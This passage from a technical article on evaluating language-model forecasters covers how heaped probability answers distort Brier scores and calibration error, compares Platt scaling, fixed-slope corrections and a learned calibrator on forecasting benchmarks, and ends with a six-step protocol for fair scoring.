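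Deleting a model's 50s is worse, because it rewards the model for answering 50 percent on hard questions. Suppose a model has an average squared error of 0.10 on 80 questions and answers 50 percent on the other 20. Its Brier score is 0.13, but deleting the 50s lowers it to 0.10. A more informative model with the same error on the 80 questions and an average of 0.20 on the hard ones would score 0.12 and look worse. It is fairer to keep the 50s in the score and report how many there were.

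### Why calibration error is unstable

Heaping causes a different problem for expected calibration error (ECE), which depends on how the researcher divides the scale into bins. Dai and Wang warn that when most answers fall on two or three values, many bins are sparse or empty and the estimates become unreliable. They use ten bins of equal width and check the results with fifteen bins and with bins that adapt to the data.

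The most popular values lie near the edges of common bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.90 and gets 48 right, then gives 50 with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 44 right. It is 6 points underconfident at 0.90 and 7 points overconfident at 0.95.

| Bins | Where 0.90 and 0.95 fall | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, with a boundary value in the upper bin | Together | 0.005 |
| Ten, with a boundary value in the lower bin | Apart | 0.065 |
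| Fifteen | Apart | 0.065 |

When the two groups share a bin, their errors nearly cancel. The calibration error can therefore change by a factor of thirteen depending only on whether boundary values go in the lower or upper bin. Both conventions are in use. Dai and colleagues put boundary values in the lower bin, and other programs put them in the upper bin.

With so few values, a researcher doesn't need bins. A table can list each stated value, how often the model gave it and how often it was right. GPT-5.2, for example, gave 95 in 42 percent of its ratings and was right about 85 percent of the time when it did. With some 1,300 such ratings, the standard error of that accuracy is about one point, so the ten-point gap is real. Rare values still need grouping, because small samples produce large gaps by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 0.6 only four times, the share it gets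 right will differ from 0.6 by 0.21 on average.

When each stated value *p<sub>k</sub>* has its own group of *n<sub>k</sub>* answers, the approximate formula that splits the Brier score into calibration, resolution and a part set by overall accuracy becomes exact:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

Here *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* is the share of right answers in the group and *ȳ* is the overall share. For the model in the example, the calibration part is 0.0043, the resolution is 0.0016 and the last part is 0.0736, so the Brier score is 0.0043 − 0.0016 + 0.0736 = 0.0763. The resolution shows that the two ratings separate easier from harder questions, but the model gives the higher rating to the harder ones. AUROC would also reveal this problem, as long as ties count as one half.

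### Platt scaling

The most common recalibration method for forecasts is Platt scaling. In the form that suits probabilities best, it works on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50 percent and grow without limit toward 0 and 100:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

With *b* = 0, this is the AIA Forecaster's formula, and the slope *a* is its exponent. A slope between 0 and 1 pulls forecasts toward 50 percent instead of pushing them away from it. The intercept *b* moves all forecasts up or down. A researcher usually chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the logarithmic score on questions with known outcomes.

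Suppose the best fit is *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.4, for a model that is overconfident and biased toward predicting that events will happen. A forecast of 80 percent has log-odds of 1.386, so *z* is 0.6 × 1.386 − 0.4 = 0.432, and the corrected forecast is 61 percent. A forecast of 50 percent becomes 40 percent, and one of 20 percent becomes 23 percent.

In this example, the correction also makes forecasts of 80 percent for an event and 20 percent for its negation add up to 83 percent instead of 100. With *b* = 0, a pair that added up to 100 would still do so after the correction.

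The log-odds of 0 and 100 percent are infinite, so no finite slope or intercept changes those answers. This matters for a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 68 percent of its answers the top rating. The researcher first has to replace 100 with a number such as 99, and the result depends on the number chosen. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by using the stated probability itself instead of its log-odds, so that *z* = *Ap* + *B*. But then no values of *A* and *B* leave every forecast unchanged. For example, *A* = 4 and *B* = −2 leave 50 percent unchanged but turn 95 percent into 86, even if the 95 was correct.

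Neither form can restore information lost in rounding. Both change every answer of 95 to the same new value, so if a model puts 85 percent of its answers on three numbers, recalibration mostly replaces those numbers with three better ones. AUROC stays the same if the slope is positive.

### When recalibration helps

The next table compares the main tests on forecasting questions. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is the method that Dai and colleagues propose.

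| Forecasts | Correction | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, averages of ten runs | Fixed slope of √3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| The same | Platt, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| The same | Platt, fitted on another benchmark | 0.114 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Platt, fitted on earlier questions | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.146 | 0.125 |
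| Qwen3-32B | Platt, fitted on earlier questions | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi questions | Platt, fitted on the earlier questions | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi questions | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.1 with search, single runs | Fixed slope of √3 | 0.152 | 0.154 |

Dai and colleagues split their Metaculus and Polymarket questions by date. They trained the calibrator on questions settled before April 2025, fitted Platt scaling on those settled between April and July, and tested both on those settled from August to January. The raw forecasts were overconfident, and Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034.

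However, 83 percent of the test events did not happen. A forecaster who knew that rate and answered 17 percent to every question would have a Brier score of 0.141, better than the raw scores of both Claude and Qwen. Platt scaling only brought Qwen level with that constant forecast. Much of the gain from a correction can come from adjusting for the fact that most events people ask about never occur.

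The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator goes further by using the question as well as the original forecast. It is a small language model that produces a distribution over possible probabilities, whose average becomes the new forecast. Dai and colleagues trained it on outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts. Unlike Platt scaling, it can adjust two forecasts of 70 percent differently, and it raised Claude's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. Without the original forecast, it did worse, scoring 0.140 on a measure where lower is better, so most of its skill came from Claude. The human crowd's average forecast was still far better than any of these, at 0.061.

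A fitted correction can transfer badly to questions from another source. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the Platt correction made Qwen's forecasts worse and raised the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. A likely reason is that events happen more often in some sets of questions than in others. If most events in the fitting data didn't happen, the correction lowers many forecasts, which does harm on a market where more events do happen. The calibrator, which takes into account what each question is about, improved the forecasts on Kalshi too.

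Alur and colleagues took their slope, √3, from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it, to avoid tailoring it to one benchmark. It performed almost as well as a fitted slope. They also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve. It reached 0.110 when fitted on the same benchmark and 0.113 when fitted on another, so the extra flexibility did not help.

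### Why the same slope helped one system and hurt another

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the slope of √3 worsened GPT-5.1's Brier score, raising it by 1.7 percent. The paper doesn't test whether this small increase could be chance, but the result clearly rules out an improvement like the AIA Forecaster's 5.6 percent.

The most likely explanation is that the later paper corrected single runs, whereas Alur and colleagues corrected averages of ten runs. One passage in the later paper also calls its inputs averages, but their score of 0.152 matches that of single runs, and the average of ten runs scored 0.142.

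Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80 percent, but individual runs err in either direction. Half of them give 50 percent and half give 94 percent, which are equally far from 80 in log-odds. Their average is 72 percent, which is too close to the middle, so pushing it outward helps. The individual runs don't all err toward the middle, so pushing them outward makes the 94 worse and doesn't improve the 50.

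| Forecast | Expected extra Brier penalty | After a slope of √3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs (50 or 94 percent) | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Average of the two (72 percent) | 0.006 | 0.001 |

In this example, averaging removes far more error than the slope does. The GPT-5.1 results fit that pattern. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6 percent, and even a method that pulled each forecast toward the average of related questions improved it by 0.9 percent. Still, the two systems used different models, prompts and questions, any of which could contribute to the difference in results. For instance, GPT-5.1 was told in its prompt that scoring would penalise overconfidence. Applying √3 to GPT-5.1's ten-run averages would show how much of the difference comes from averaging.

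The slope had a larger effect on complementarity. It raised the average squared distance between a negation pair's sum and 100 percent by 61 percent, which increased the root-mean-square distance from 21.6 to 27.5 points. A fixed slope without an intercept leaves consistent pairs consistent, but it widens existing gaps near the middle of the scale. For example, if a model gives 60 percent to both an event and its negation, the corrected forecasts are both 67 percent, and their sum rises from 120 to 134 percent.

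Groups of three or more outcomes behave differently, because a slope above 1 lowers every probability below 50 percent. Four outcomes at 25 percent each add up to 100 before the correction and only 52 after it. For four outcomes at 40 percent each, the total falls from 160 to 133, which is closer to 100. In the test, these effects nearly balanced, and the squared error for such groups fell by 5 percent.

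Since an event's outcome also settles its negation, the paper could score the negated questions too. GPT-5.1 did worse on them, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152. It might seem wise to combine the two answers by averaging *p* with 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability of the negation. The published figures allow an estimate of the result. The Brier score of the average equals the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the squared inconsistency:

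$$\frac{0.1517+0.1765}{2}-\frac{0.0468}{4}\approx0.152$$

That is no better than the original answer alone, so averaging the two answers would not have improved the forecasts here, though the negation is still a useful check on a model. Averaging ten runs of the original question did improve the forecasts, but it takes more queries. Also running the negations ten times cut the squared inconsistency of the pairs by 76 percent.

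### Fitting on questions that really are new

A correction fitted to outcomes can be wrong if the questions behind them are poorly chosen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways past questions can mislead researchers. One is that selecting questions that already have an answer makes some outcomes impossible. In a test run in 2025, a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can only have the answer "no", because a "yes" would have had to wait until 2026. Questions such as whether a war will begin before 2036 have the opposite problem, since only a "yes" can settle them early.

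Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in a benchmark by Halawi and colleagues had this second flaw. Alur and colleagues fitted their transferred correction on the same benchmark. A few flawed questions probably don't explain why that correction did worse, but a larger number would bias the intercept upward.

Splitting related questions at random can put the answer to a test question in the fitting data. For example, an election result reveals who won the primary. If many questions depend on one election, 500 questions may amount to far fewer independent tests, and a forecaster who bets everything on one candidate has a good chance of leading the benchmark by luck. A correction that pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1 can benefit in the same way.

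### A short protocol

A researcher can guard against most of these problems with modest effort. The steps below are for scoring a model on yes-or-no forecasting questions.

1. Pilot the scale. Put a few hundred spare questions to the model on at least two scales, such as 0–100 and 0–20. Count the different values it uses and the answers outside the range. Then fix the scale, the prompt and the temperature before the real test begins.
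2. Print the histogram. Show every stated value in the individual replies, before any averaging or correction, with the number of events that happened at each. Compare the bar at 50 with those at 40 and 60, not with 49 and 51.
3. Ask the negation of each question in a separate conversation. Report the average sum of the two answers, which shows the direction of any bias, as well as the typical distance from 100. If a model writes the negations, check a sample by hand. The GPT-5.1 study found no faults in 50, which still leaves room for an error rate of up to 5.8 percent, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05.
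4. Vary the wording. Use several neutral versions of each question and report how much the score changes between them. A difference between two models that is smaller than this variation says little about which is better.
5. Fit corrections on held-out questions that were settled before the test questions opened. Compare the corrected forecasts with the raw ones, with a plain average of several runs and with a constant forecast at the base rate. To estimate the uncertainty, resample the questions many times, keeping related ones together, and compute the difference between the two methods in each sample.
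6. Report everything. Publish the prompts, the raw replies, the number of refusals and 50s, and the Brier score and AUROC before and after each correction. Give the fitted slope and intercept too, and include the corrections that did not help.
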